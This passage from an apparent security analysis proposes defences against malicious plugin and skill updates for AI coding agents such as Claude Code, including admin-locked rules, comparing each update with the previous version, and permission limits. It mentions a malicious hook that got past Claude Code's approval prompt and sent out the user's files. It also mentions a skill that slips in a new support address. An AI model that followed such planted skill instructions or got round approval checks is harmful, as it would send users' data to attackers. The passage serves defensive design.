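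The rule would have to cover manual updates, plugins that other plugins depend on, and plugins that follow the user's claude.ai account. It should also be stored where the agent can't edit it. In Claude Code, it could go in the settings that administrators can already use to restrict which marketplaces staff may add, since users and projects can't override them.

### Limits on plugins that haven't proved themselves

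Delays and scans both fail if nobody notices anything wrong, so it is worth limiting what a new version can do. Red Hat points out that Claude Code doesn't run plugins in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks access to the rest of the machine.

A marketplace or an agent could instead compare each update with the previous version. An update that only corrects a few instructions and uses the same files and addresses could go through after the normal delay. One that adds a hook, contacts a new web address or reads a folder that the old version didn't could wait longer, or run without those additions until the user approves them. In the database skill example, the comparison would reveal the new support address whether or not a scanner flagged the sentence as malicious. Red Hat similarly advises people reviewing skills by hand to look for anything that goes beyond the skill's purpose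 and any path by which data could leave the machine.

These limits would have to apply to the agent as well as to the plugin's code, because a skill has no program of its own to confine. The agent carries out the skill's instructions with the agent's permissions. While a recently changed skill is in use, the agent could ask the user before it opens a password file or sends data to an unfamiliar address. But Red Hat cites researchers at PromptArmor who built a malicious hook that got past Claude Code's approval prompt and sent out the user's files. The limit therefore needs to be one that a plugin can't switch off.

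A restriction like this would have reduced the damage from most attacks that steal passwords, even if the payload had stayed dormant for a month, as long as the limits were still in force when it activated. It would have done less against postmark-mcp, because an email server has to be able to send email, and the stolen copies went out by the same route as the genuine messages.
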